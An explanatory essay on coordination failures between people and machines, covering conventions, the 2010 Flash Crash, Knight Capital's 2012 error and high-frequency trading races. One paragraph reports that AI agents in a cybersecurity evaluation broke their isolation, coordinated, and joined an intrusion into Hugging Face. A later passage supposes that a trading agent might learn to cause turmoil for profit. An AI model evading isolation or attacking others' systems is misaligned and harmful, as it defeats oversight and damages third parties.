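# Coordination Failures When AI Agents and Humans Share the Same Institutions

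## What it means for people and machines to share an institution

An institution is a lasting set of rules, written and unwritten, under which many parties deal with each other. Stock exchanges, Wikipedia, road traffic and scientific peer review are all institutions. For most of their history, every party was a person or an organisation in which people made the decisions. Now programs also place and cancel orders on exchanges, correct and remove edits on Wikipedia, drive cars and write scientific papers, largely under rules that people made for other people. A mixed population is a group in which people and machines both act and affect each other's results.

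A coordination failure in a mixed population leaves everyone with a worse outcome than one they could have reached. It can happen even when the machines work exactly as their makers intended and the people act sensibly. This distinguishes it from trouble caused by machines that malfunction or people who misuse them.

### Institutions and conventions

In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction", a definition many social scientists still use. He included formal rules such as laws, informal constraints such as norms and conventions, and the ways people enforce both. He distinguished institutions, which are the rules of the game, from organisations, which are players in it. On an exchange, for example, the procedure for matching orders is one of the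 rules, and a trading firm is a player. North added that people with bargaining power tend to write the formal rules to suit themselves, so there is no reason to assume an institution worked well before machines arrived.

Many of the unwritten rules are conventions. A convention is a way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it, though another way would have worked as well. Some groups greet each other with a handshake and others with a bow, and either works if everyone in the group does it. The philosopher David Lewis analysed the idea in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) calls his account arguably still the received view.

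The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's conditions for a regularity to be a convention in a group. Everyone must conform to it, expect everyone else to conform, and have roughly the same preferences as the others about the possible outcomes. Each member must also prefer general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform. There must be some incompatible alternative that everyone would have accepted on the same terms. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

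Philosophers have criticized nearly every clause of this definition. Margaret Gilbert points out that a social circle can have a convention of sending thank-you notes even when hardly anyone still sends them. The clause about expectations seems the most important for populations that include both people and machines. A machine can conform to a convention because someone programmed it to, without any expectation about what others will do, and it will then go on conforming after everyone else has changed. A person who meets the machine also can't assume that it has the knowledge that "everyone" has.

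### Coordination failure, conflict and attack

A coordination failure leaves the parties worse off than they could have been if their actions or expectations had matched. Economists often use the term more narrowly. The economist Jean-Robert Tyran explains it in the encyclopedia entry *Coordination Failure* with a game in which two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they get 1 each, and if both choose B, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Two players who both choose A are stuck, because neither gains by switching to B alone. Tyran uses "coordination failure" only for that trap and calls a simple mismatch "miscoordination". The wider definition covers both, but they need different remedies. Two parties who mismatch may only have to learn each other's habits, while a group in the trap has to switch together.

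Neither problem requires the players to want different things. Tyran shows this by changing one payoff in his game, so that a player who chooses A against B gets 3 instead of 1. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. A now gives a player more whatever the other does, so both choose A and get 1 when they could have had 2. Better information about the other player would not help, because their interests now conflict.

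*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems. It uses "miscoordination" when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate and "conflict" when their goals differ. It adds collusion, where agents cooperate although others need them to compete, and treats security threats separately. An attack can depend on excellent coordination, and *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an example. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found a way to communicate, although they were meant to work in isolation. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and divided up the work. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

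Real cases often mix shared and conflicting interests. Two friends may want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. If they eat together, each scores 2 at their favourite and 1 at the other place, and eating alone scores 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through this game. If each friend chooses independently at random, picking their favourite two times in three, each averages 2/3, and neither can do better by changing only their own odds. If both follow a single coin toss, each averages 3/2. A traffic light coordinates drivers similarly. Much of an institution's value lies in shared signals like these, which help only the parties who see them and read them in the same way.

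### Bots, trading algorithms, trained models and agents

Machines differ in how much of their behaviour a person wrote down beforehand. A bot acts through an account or interface under fixed instructions. Most Wikipedia bots are simple and match text patterns or apply rules of thumb, according to *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of a review that *Nature Human Behaviour* published as *A new sociology of humans and machines*. A trading algorithm places and cancels orders in a market without a person approving each one. It may be as rigid as a bot but much faster.

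A trained model, such as a filter that scores posts for abuse, learns its behaviour from data. Its maker can test what it does but cannot point to the line of code responsible. An AI agent, now usually built on a language model, chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) draw the important boundary between systems that make such choices and systems that don't. They regard trading algorithms that execute a preset strategy as a society of the firms that run them, because the firms made the choices.

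That boundary is less firm than it sounds. A trading algorithm can contain a trained model, and Hammond and colleagues concede that what counts as an agent is not always clear. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because findings about simple machines may not hold for capable ones. *When Bots Join the Team* (Shi and Gong, 2026) followed 2,991 projects on GitHub, a site for collaborative software development, for two years before and after each project adopted its first bot. Conflict cascades, in which contributors repeatedly overwrite one another's work, became less common afterward. The study had no comparison group of projects without bots, so the bots may not have caused the change. The bots were also predictable, rule-following programs that did not converse, and Shi and Gong call any extension to more capable agents conjectural.

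The kind of machine also affects who can repair a failure and how. The operator, the person or organisation that runs a bot or agent and can be asked to answer for it, can rewrite a bot's rule directly. A trained model may need new data and new training. An agent can often adopt a convention from a plain instruction, but it may then pursue its goal in a way nobody thought to rule out.

### What institutions built for people rely on

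As *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) puts it, human institutions "carry assumptions about their occupants". While every participant met these assumptions, few people had reason to state them. Four of them matter especially for coordination.

- People react at similar speeds, so someone who sees a process going wrong usually has time to object or withdraw. Machines can go through many rounds of action and response before a person steps in, and in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US markets, fast algorithms made the swings larger.
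- Effort limits volume. A paper, a complaint or a bug report costs its author time, and this keeps the number low enough for others to read. An agent can produce such things at a scale that the readers cannot match.
- People who work in the same institution mostly know its unwritten rules. A machine has only the conventions that its makers coded or its training data contained, and two machines can differ on these as well, as when Wikipedia's bots undo each other's edits.
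- People can usually tell who they are dealing with and make a fair guess at the motive. An operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent at will, so a familiar name no longer guarantees a familiar party.

The assumptions support one another. Törnberg describes how peer review relied on the effort of doing research and on professional norms of reciprocity, which lasting reputations helped sustain. Easy copying of agents weakens all three at once. It also removes the partly independent judgement that human reviewers bring without trying. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so ten approvals from them may carry little more weight than one.

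Copying software makes it uncertain how many parties an institution has. Gurney and Morstatter ran a simulation in which sixteen service providers and sixteen exact copies of their planning software worked for eight customers. The software completed the same 64 tasks in the same way under three sets of rules. The first set treated each copy as a new independent supplier, which made 40 economic participants. The second treated the copies as licensed capacity belonging to the original providers, which made 24. The third treated each copy as a successor that shared its provider's duties, which again made 40. The simulation did not test which rules work best, but it shows that nobody can tell from the software who owes the work and who should be paid.

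### A worked example

A small model isolates the assumption about shared conventions. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each follows convention A or convention B. Both members of a pair score 1 if their conventions match and 0 otherwise. All the humans follow A, and all the machines, which make up a share m of the population, follow B. Nobody gains from a mismatch, so there is no conflict of interest.

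If machines make up a share m of the population, a pair consists of two humans with probability (1−m)² and two machines with probability m², so it matches with probability (1−m)² + m². With m = 0.2, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the other 32% of meetings fail. Humans fail in 20% of their meetings, when they meet machines, while machines fail in 80% of theirs, when they meet humans.

| Share of machines (m) | Meetings that fail | Failure rate for each human | Failure rate for each machine |
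|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 32% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 80% | 20% |

If the machines learn A, every meeting succeeds without anyone's goals changing. But no human gains by switching to B while m is below one half. A human who keeps to A scores 1−m on average, and one who switches scores m, because they can then coordinate with the machines but not with the other humans. At m = 0.2, switching lowers a human's average score from 0.8 to 0.2.

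A single machine, by contrast, raises its average from 0.2 to 0.8 by switching from B to A. The mismatch can therefore last only if the machines cannot adapt, or if their operators do not notice the loss or do not bear it. Once machines make up more than half of the population, each human does better by adopting B, even if no person had ever chosen it.

Hammond and colleagues produced a mismatch of this type between two machines. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on US driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian conventions, which have drivers pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes (77.5%), while copies without this training failed in two. Because the researchers trained the models to differ, the failure rate doesn't measure how often real vehicles would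 clash. They expect better communication between systems to prevent many such failures, except where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources.

### Three orders of effect

In the worked example, the humans never react to the machines. Tsvetkova and colleagues call this a first-order effect. Machines act differently from people, so collective results change even if nobody knows machines are present. Second-order effects arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines also interact with each other. Third-order effects change how people relate to each other. Merely suspecting that machines are present can change how someone behaves, and people can carry habits formed with machines into their dealings with each other.

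If people always recognise machines, and follow B with machines and A with each other, every meeting succeeds even though the machines have learned nothing. If people instead misjudge their partner in one meeting out of ten, in either direction, 18% of meetings between humans fail, because two humans match only when both judge correctly or both are wrong. With m = 0.2, each human still does slightly better overall than by always following A, failing in 16.4% of meetings instead of 20%. Once the error rate passes one in eight, they would do better to always follow A.

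Experiments have found both of these higher-order effects. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, until the experimenters disclosed which partners were bots. In another study, pairs of people steered robotic vehicles remotely. Automatic steering assistance reduced reciprocity between the drivers, and the reduction lasted after the experimenters switched the assistance off. Yasseri and colleagues warn that this persistence is not enough to make a new social norm, which would need shared expectations and repeated reinforcement.

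Because a machine's effects depend on how people react as well as on what the machine does, "what helps in one context can hinder in another", as Tsvetkova and colleagues write. Their review draws on selected examples, so it cannot show which outcome is more common. Speed lets trading algorithms remove pricing errors, but it also leaves people too little time to correct the algorithms' own errors. Bots that acted with a little randomness from central positions in a network helped human groups agree sooner on hard problems by moving them away from poor solutions, but few people would want the same randomness in a self-driving car. Being unresponsive to others can also help or hinder. In some experiments, bots that cooperated whatever others did raised cooperation among the people around them. In a group-formation game, however, bots that had learned from human behaviour adapted too slowly,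 and mixed groups did worse than groups of only people or only bots.

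## Speed: crashes that unfold faster than people can respond

A trader who notices an absurdly low price can stop trading, call the exchange or buy, but only if there is time. The damage from an error is roughly the rate of harmful actions multiplied by the time it takes to notice and stop them. If nobody notices for an hour, a clerk who enters one wrong order a minute makes 60 mistakes, while a program that sends a thousand a second makes 3.6 million.

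Selling in a crash seldom continues at a constant rate, because other parties respond to what they see. Suppose each round of forced selling sets off another that is 10% larger, so that the selling grows a hundredfold in about 48 rounds. This takes 48 minutes if traders need a minute to see a price and react, and someone will probably have questioned it by then. It takes half a second if programs react in ten milliseconds. The same cascade would have grown among human traders, but at machine speed people have no chance to interrupt it. If each round is instead 10% smaller than the last, the selling dies out by itself, and faster machines only make it end sooner.

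False information can start such a chain as easily as a real sale. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, lists a 2013 flash crash that followed a false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. A phone call could have refuted the report, but prices moved before people could check it.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

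In little more than half an hour on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss. The standard account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, released that September by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading.

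The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group started an algorithm to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. The market was already volatile and had fewer waiting orders than usual. The group set the algorithm to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size, which the group made with a mix of manual trading and more cautious algorithms, had taken more than five hours.

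Volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. If one trader buys 100 contracts from the algorithm and sells them to a second, who sells them to a third, the recorded volume is 300, although only the third trader still holds the contracts. A rule that ties sales to 9% of volume would then allow the algorithm to sell 27 more.

At first there were enough buyers. They included long-term investors, high-frequency traders (firms whose programs trade very often and seldom hold a position for long) and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which moved some of the selling pressure to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had built up, and the price fell by about 3%. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings grew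 by only about 200. They were largely passing the same contracts around, and the price fell another 1.7%.

Many other buyers had left by then. Their systems had automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and how much risk the firm was carrying. Each firm had a good reason to stop, but together they left the algorithm with almost nobody to sell to. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

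At that moment an automatic safeguard on the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group, which runs the exchange, reported that the market reopened slightly higher, at 1056.75 points, and reached 1097 within three minutes. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It sold the other 40,000 faster, in roughly the next six minutes, while the price was rising. So there were willing buyers all along, but for a few minutes they and the seller failed to find each other.

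The worst prices came in individual shares, where trading had not paused. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. With ordinary buyers gone, some of these orders could only be filled at placeholder bids that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled them. By 3:08 most prices were close to where they had been.

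An early review by CME found no evidence of improper or illegal activity. In 2015, however, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with spoofing, which means placing orders he intended to cancel, in this case large sell orders on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed, and the staff report's account does not depend on them.

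### Too few buyers, or buyers in the wrong place

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues attribute the fall to the limited capacity of the firms that stand between buyers and sellers. They used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, including the account on each side, to sort more than 15,000 accounts by trading pattern. They classified sixteen as high-frequency traders, which accounted for 34% of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

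They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days. Slower market makers, of whom roughly 190 were active on an ordinary day, never held more than 1,500. Yet in the minutes before the low, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought. Other traders had to buy the difference, and would do so only at a much lower price.

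Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the fast traders had changed their behaviour. For every second, they compared the change in the traders' holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. While prices fell, this relationship was much the same for the fast traders as on the ordinary days, but it shifted for the slower market makers. This is evidence against the popular idea that the fast traders panicked. They may still have deepened the fall, because their usual strategy included selling those 2,000 contracts into a falling market. The comparison also cannot establish cause, because prices and holdings affect each other.

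*The flash crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) places the failure in the links between markets. Normally, arbitrageurs buy where a large seller is selling and quickly resell elsewhere, which connects the seller to buyers in every market. If they stop, the seller reaches only local buyers, as *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* (Menkveld, 2017) explains. Menkveld and Yueshen could not observe arbitrage directly, so they measured how far prices for the same thing differed across venues. Seconds before the crash, the differences became abnormally large, both between the E-mini and SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and in 31 of the hardest-hit shares. The shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash.

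Menkveld and Yueshen rightly call this evidence "suggestive", because prices might diverge when arbitrage has failed or when a crash has begun on one venue and not yet on the others. There is also some tension with the trading records, in which Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group that probably included many arbitrageurs bought most of the excess that long-term investors were selling. Both accounts can be true if arbitrageurs absorbed the selling for most of the fall and the link between venues broke near the end. The E-mini trades in only one place, so a study of E-mini records alone could not have detected the break.

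The two explanations imply different remedies. If the market ran short of capacity to absorb the selling, large sellers should sell more slowly, or some firms should have a duty to keep buying, which no firm had in the E-mini. If the link between markets broke, an alarm on price differences would help. Menkveld recommends such an alarm, but it gives only seconds of notice, so only a program could act on it in time.

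### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Flash Crash required the actions of many firms, none of which had to malfunction. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, caused its own disaster on 1 August 2012 through a software error. The records show unusually clearly how the time needed to stop a machine determines the damage. The facts come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

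Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and no second person checked.

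When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders it generated 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for each order. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and about $3.15 billion of unintended sales. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

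If the trades had accumulated at a steady rate and the loss had grown in proportion, stopping earlier would have limited the damage as follows.

| Time until the orders stop | Trades | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million | $170,000 |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million | $10 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 45 minutes (actual) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

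The real savings would probably have been larger, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price. Knight already had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, which at the average rate the account would have passed within a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The screen on which staff watched positions did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

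Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of staff with the error message "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the first bad trade. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, staff looked for the cause while the router was still running. They misread the fault, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made Power Peg run on those as well and increased the rate of bad trades.

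Other traders could not tell Knight's mistaken orders from ordinary ones. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume, so some people paid too much that morning and others got a bargain. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the errors. It also found that Knight had failed to learn from an earlier error. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

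Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. The SEC adopted the rule six months after the Flash Crash. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied with the rule. But the staff had mostly confirmed that the existing controls worked, and had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

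### Price spikes that last less than a second

Most very fast price movements never reach the news. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) searched for them in US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011. They defined a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times in a row and falling by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike as the equivalent rise. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to recognise a threat on the board.

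Events shorter than about a second followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as a transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines only, where many programs use the same few strategies. If so, the spikes would be smaller events of the same kind as the Flash Crash. But the data contained only prices, and did not show who had traded or whether any program had reacted to another.

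In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) studied the four most volatile months of 2006 to 2011 and attributed the mini-crashes chiefly to aggressive use of intermarket sweep orders and to the split of trading among many venues. US rules generally forbid an exchange to execute an order at a worse price than another exchange is displaying. An intermarket sweep order tells the exchange to execute at once because the trader is taking care of the better prices elsewhere. That obligation covers only the best price on each exchange, so a large sell order can use up one exchange's bids at worse and worse prices while better bids, just below the best ones on other exchanges, go unused.

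On this account, one order can cause ten downward ticks in a second without any chain reaction, so the count of 18,520 events does not measure how often machines trigger each other's trades. Evidence on who is trading is more useful for that. *HFTs and Flash Events Trading Activity and Liquidity Dynamics around MFCs* summarises a study by Bellia and colleagues (2018) of 65 flash crashes in 37 large French shares during 2013. High-frequency traders triggered about 70% of them, sold more as prices fell and did not help the recovery. This reflects worse on high-frequency traders than the E-mini finding does, though it covers single shares, where a few fast sellers make up more of the market.

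### Pauses and price bands

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts or slows activity when a set limit is crossed. The United States already had one for the whole stock market in 2010, but it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the Flash Crash stopped short of that. The safeguard that did act, CME's Stop Logic, took effect when a chain of stop orders was about to push the E-mini more than six index points beyond its current range. The exchange stopped executing trades for five seconds but still let traders enter, change and cancel orders. An auction then set a single price at which trading resumed.

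The five-second pause was too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, but it could give traders time to enter the buy orders the market lacked. The selling pressure was also temporary, and because the E-mini traded in only one place, a halt there stopped all trading in it. CME Group told US officials that the futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. Although CME had an interest in that conclusion and we cannot know from one episode what prices would have done without a pause, the timing is evidence that the pause helped.

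A joint advisory committee of the two regulators agreed that the pause had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee also warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Orders are then missing because traders are still working out what a contract is now worth.

US exchanges later added a system called limit up-limit down, which blocks trades in a security outside a set price band. The band follows the security's average price over the last five minutes. For most large companies, it extends 5% above and below that average, and further near the market's open and close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security halts for five minutes.

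The system's hardest early test came on 24 August 2015, when US markets opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, an average of nearly three each. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a share, and its price stays close to the value of the basket because arbitrageurs buy one and sell the other when they diverge. That morning, many of the underlying shares opened late or were halted themselves. Arbitrageurs could not work out what the baskets were worth or trade them as a hedge, so they held back, and some funds sold for far less than the shares they contained. Repeat halts often occurred because a fund reopened at a poor price and soon reached the limit of its price band again.

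So a halt protects the price of the halted asset, but it can remove information that people need to price other assets. The E-mini pause avoided this by covering the whole contract at once and ending within seconds. Traders may also rush to sell before an expected halt. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days, because it had closed the market early on two of them. Its limits of 5% and 7% were so close together that when trading resumed after the first halt, people had a reason to sell before the second.

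Slowing all trading would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would also give up some benefits of algorithmic trading. In experiments that Tsvetkova and colleagues review, the presence of algorithmic traders made human traders act more rationally and reduced price bubbles. Some of the demand for speed comes from market rules that reward being first, and those rules can be changed without halting trading.

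### AI agents in trading

*Financial Stability in Focus*, published by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee in April 2025, describes two ways AI agents could add to the danger. Firms that rely on similar models or data may take similar positions and sell together under stress. An agent might also learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without anyone at the firm intending this. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the committee did not attribute any past crash to an AI agent.

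The first scenario could happen even with fairly slow agents. A language model that reasons for five seconds before each trade is far slower than the programs that traded the E-mini. But if each round of selling sets off another that is 10% larger, selling grows roughly a hundredfold in 48 rounds, which take four minutes at five seconds each. Knight's staff needed 45 minutes to stop a fault inside their own firm. How strongly each sale prompts others matters more than the agents' speed, and agents built on the same model are likely to agree about when to sell.

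This also limits what a pause can do. The 2010 pause helped because other traders saw low prices as a chance to buy. If most of the traders who return after a halt run the same model, they may return to sell. Tsvetkova and colleagues therefore want regulators to pay attention to the diversity of machines in a market, which an exchange cannot restore during a five-second pause. Hard limits on each firm's orders, of the kind Knight lacked, work regardless of which model the firm uses. They would have stopped Knight almost at once but done little on 6 May 2010, because the mutual fund group sold exactly as many contracts as it intended.

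## Speed: market rules that reward being first

Order limits and trading pauses guard against errors and panics, but fast trading also has a cost on quiet days, when every program works as intended. This happens because exchanges still handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive, a rule inherited from the era of human traders.

First come, first served is a sensible rule among human traders, because someone who needs a second to react gains little from a cable that saves a thousandth of a second. But many trading programs react to the same news at practically the same moment, and the exchange still has to put one of them first. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this rule lets the fastest firm profit from public news at investors' expense.

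### How public news becomes a prize

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell. If a share is worth $10.00, the firm might offer to sell it for slightly more and buy it for slightly less. The difference between the share's value and either price is the half-spread, x, which an investor pays to trade immediately.

Suppose news then raises the share's value by 4 cents, and everyone sees it at the same time. The market maker tries to cancel its outdated offer, while other firms try to buy at the old price, a practice traders call sniping. If N equally fast firms react, including the market maker, each has a one-in-N chance that the exchange handles its message first. With ten firms, the market maker fails to cancel in time nine times out of ten.

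Let investors arrive at rate a per hour, and let jumps of size J, up or down, arrive at rate b. The market maker earns x from each investor and loses J − x each time a rival snipes it, so its expected profit per hour is a·x − b·(J − x)·(N − 1)/N. Each sniper wins one jump in N and expects b·(J − x)/N. Any of these firms can take either role, so competition moves the spread until both pay the same:

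a·x − b·(J − x)·(N − 1)/N = b·(J − x)/N, which simplifies to a·x = b·(J − x).

The number of firms cancels out, leaving x = b·J/(a + b). With 100 investors and 10 four-cent jumps per hour, x is 40/110, or about 0.36 cents, and investors pay about 36 cents an hour in total. Sniping only moves money from one trading firm to another, so the firms as a group collect those 36 cents.

In older theories of markets, a spread like this compensates market makers for trading with people who know more than they do, but here nobody knows more. The formula for the spread does not include the firms' speed, so investors pay the same whether the race takes a second or a microsecond (a millionth of a second). The firms would keep more of the 36 cents if they all stayed slower, but a firm that falls behind the others loses its share of the prize, so each keeps spending on microwave links and specialised hardware.

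### What the races cost

For years nobody could say how much money was at stake, because ordinary market data contain only successful orders, not those that arrive too late to snipe a quote. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) solved this by using the messages between traders and the exchange, which include failed attempts. The dataset contained 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, covering FTSE 350 shares over 43 trading days in 2015.

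They counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade on or cancel the same quote, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The first winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by only 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because the exchange's own computers took slightly longer to pass it on.

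For a typical FTSE 100 share, the day's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner had lost money one second later. Even so, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost 0.0053% of the value of all other trading. Investors paid an effective spread of just over 0.03%, so trading would be about 17% cheaper without the races.

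Aquilina and colleagues put the total cost of races to trade first at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to every other exchange. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Ordinary households hardly notice this cost, as the researchers acknowledge, but large investors do.

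The pattern of winners fits the model. Six firms won 82% of the races, and the same six were also among the losers in most races, as expected if chance decides among equally fast rivals. About 90% of races ended with a successful snipe and 10% with a successful cancellation. The six fastest firms did about 80% of the sniping but had posted only 42% of the quotes that snipers hit, so on balance they took money from slower firms. A slow market maker loses every race and breaks even only if a·x = b·(J − x). This condition gives the same spread as before, so investors pay no less when the firm serving them has stayed out of the arms race.

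### Auctions and delays

Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. If news arrives during the interval, the market maker can cancel its outdated quotes until the interval ends. A rival that is 79 microseconds faster benefits only if the news arrives in the last 79 microseconds, which is 0.08% of a tenth-of-a-second interval.

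Even then the market maker loses little. If several firms want its outdated $10.00 offer when the share is worth $10.04, they have to outbid one another, because arriving first no longer wins the trade. Their bids push the auction price towards $10.04, and the market maker receives that price.

The orders have to stay hidden until the auction closes. Online auctions with a fixed deadline and visible bids have led to a different contest over timing, in which programs bid at the last moment. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that late bidding works mainly against amateurs who raise their bids in small steps, and that buyers who use the programs gain little or nothing.

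An easier change is to delay incoming orders very briefly but exempt cancellations, which gives the market maker a head start. Delaying every message equally wouldn't help, since they would all still arrive in the same order. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) compares both remedies in a model where some investors do research that makes prices more accurate. In this model, fast traders narrow the spread, but they also react before the researchers have finished trading, which makes research less profitable. Either remedy gives a better combination of cheap trading and accurate prices than the usual rules allow.

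One drawback of delays is that an investor may send an order to buy at a displayed price and find the offer gone by the time the delay ends. Aquilina and colleagues list delays that five exchanges proposed between 2015 and 2019, and note that regulators have not reached a consensus on them.

Citadel Securities, a large market-making firm with a stake in the answer, raises two objections to batch auctions in *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022). The first is that traders do not know until the auction ends whether they have bought anything, which makes it harder to buy in one market and sell in another at the same time. The second is that if the exchange shares out scarce offers in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to ask for more than they want. Models also give conflicting results on stability. Budish and colleagues told the CFTC that batching should make small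 flash crashes less likely, because market makers would offer more shares at each price. Ge and Yang (2025), in *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation*, find that auctions make trading cheaper but prices more volatile.

### Taiwan's switch in 2020

The best field evidence comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which moved the other way. On 23 March 2020 it switched all its shares from auctions every five seconds to continuous trading. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with similar shares in South Korea, which had a similar experience of the early pandemic. They left out February to April and compared the three months before with the three months after.

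Market makers' losses from prices moving against them just after a trade rose by 36.4%, much as the theory predicts. Their other costs and profits, which researchers can measure only together, fell by 10.9%, possibly because they no longer had to hold unwanted shares until the next auction. Overall, investors paid effective spreads about 5.1% higher, though in less traded shares the two changes cancelled out. Prices did not become clearly more accurate, which weakens the defence that sniping brings prices up to date quickly.

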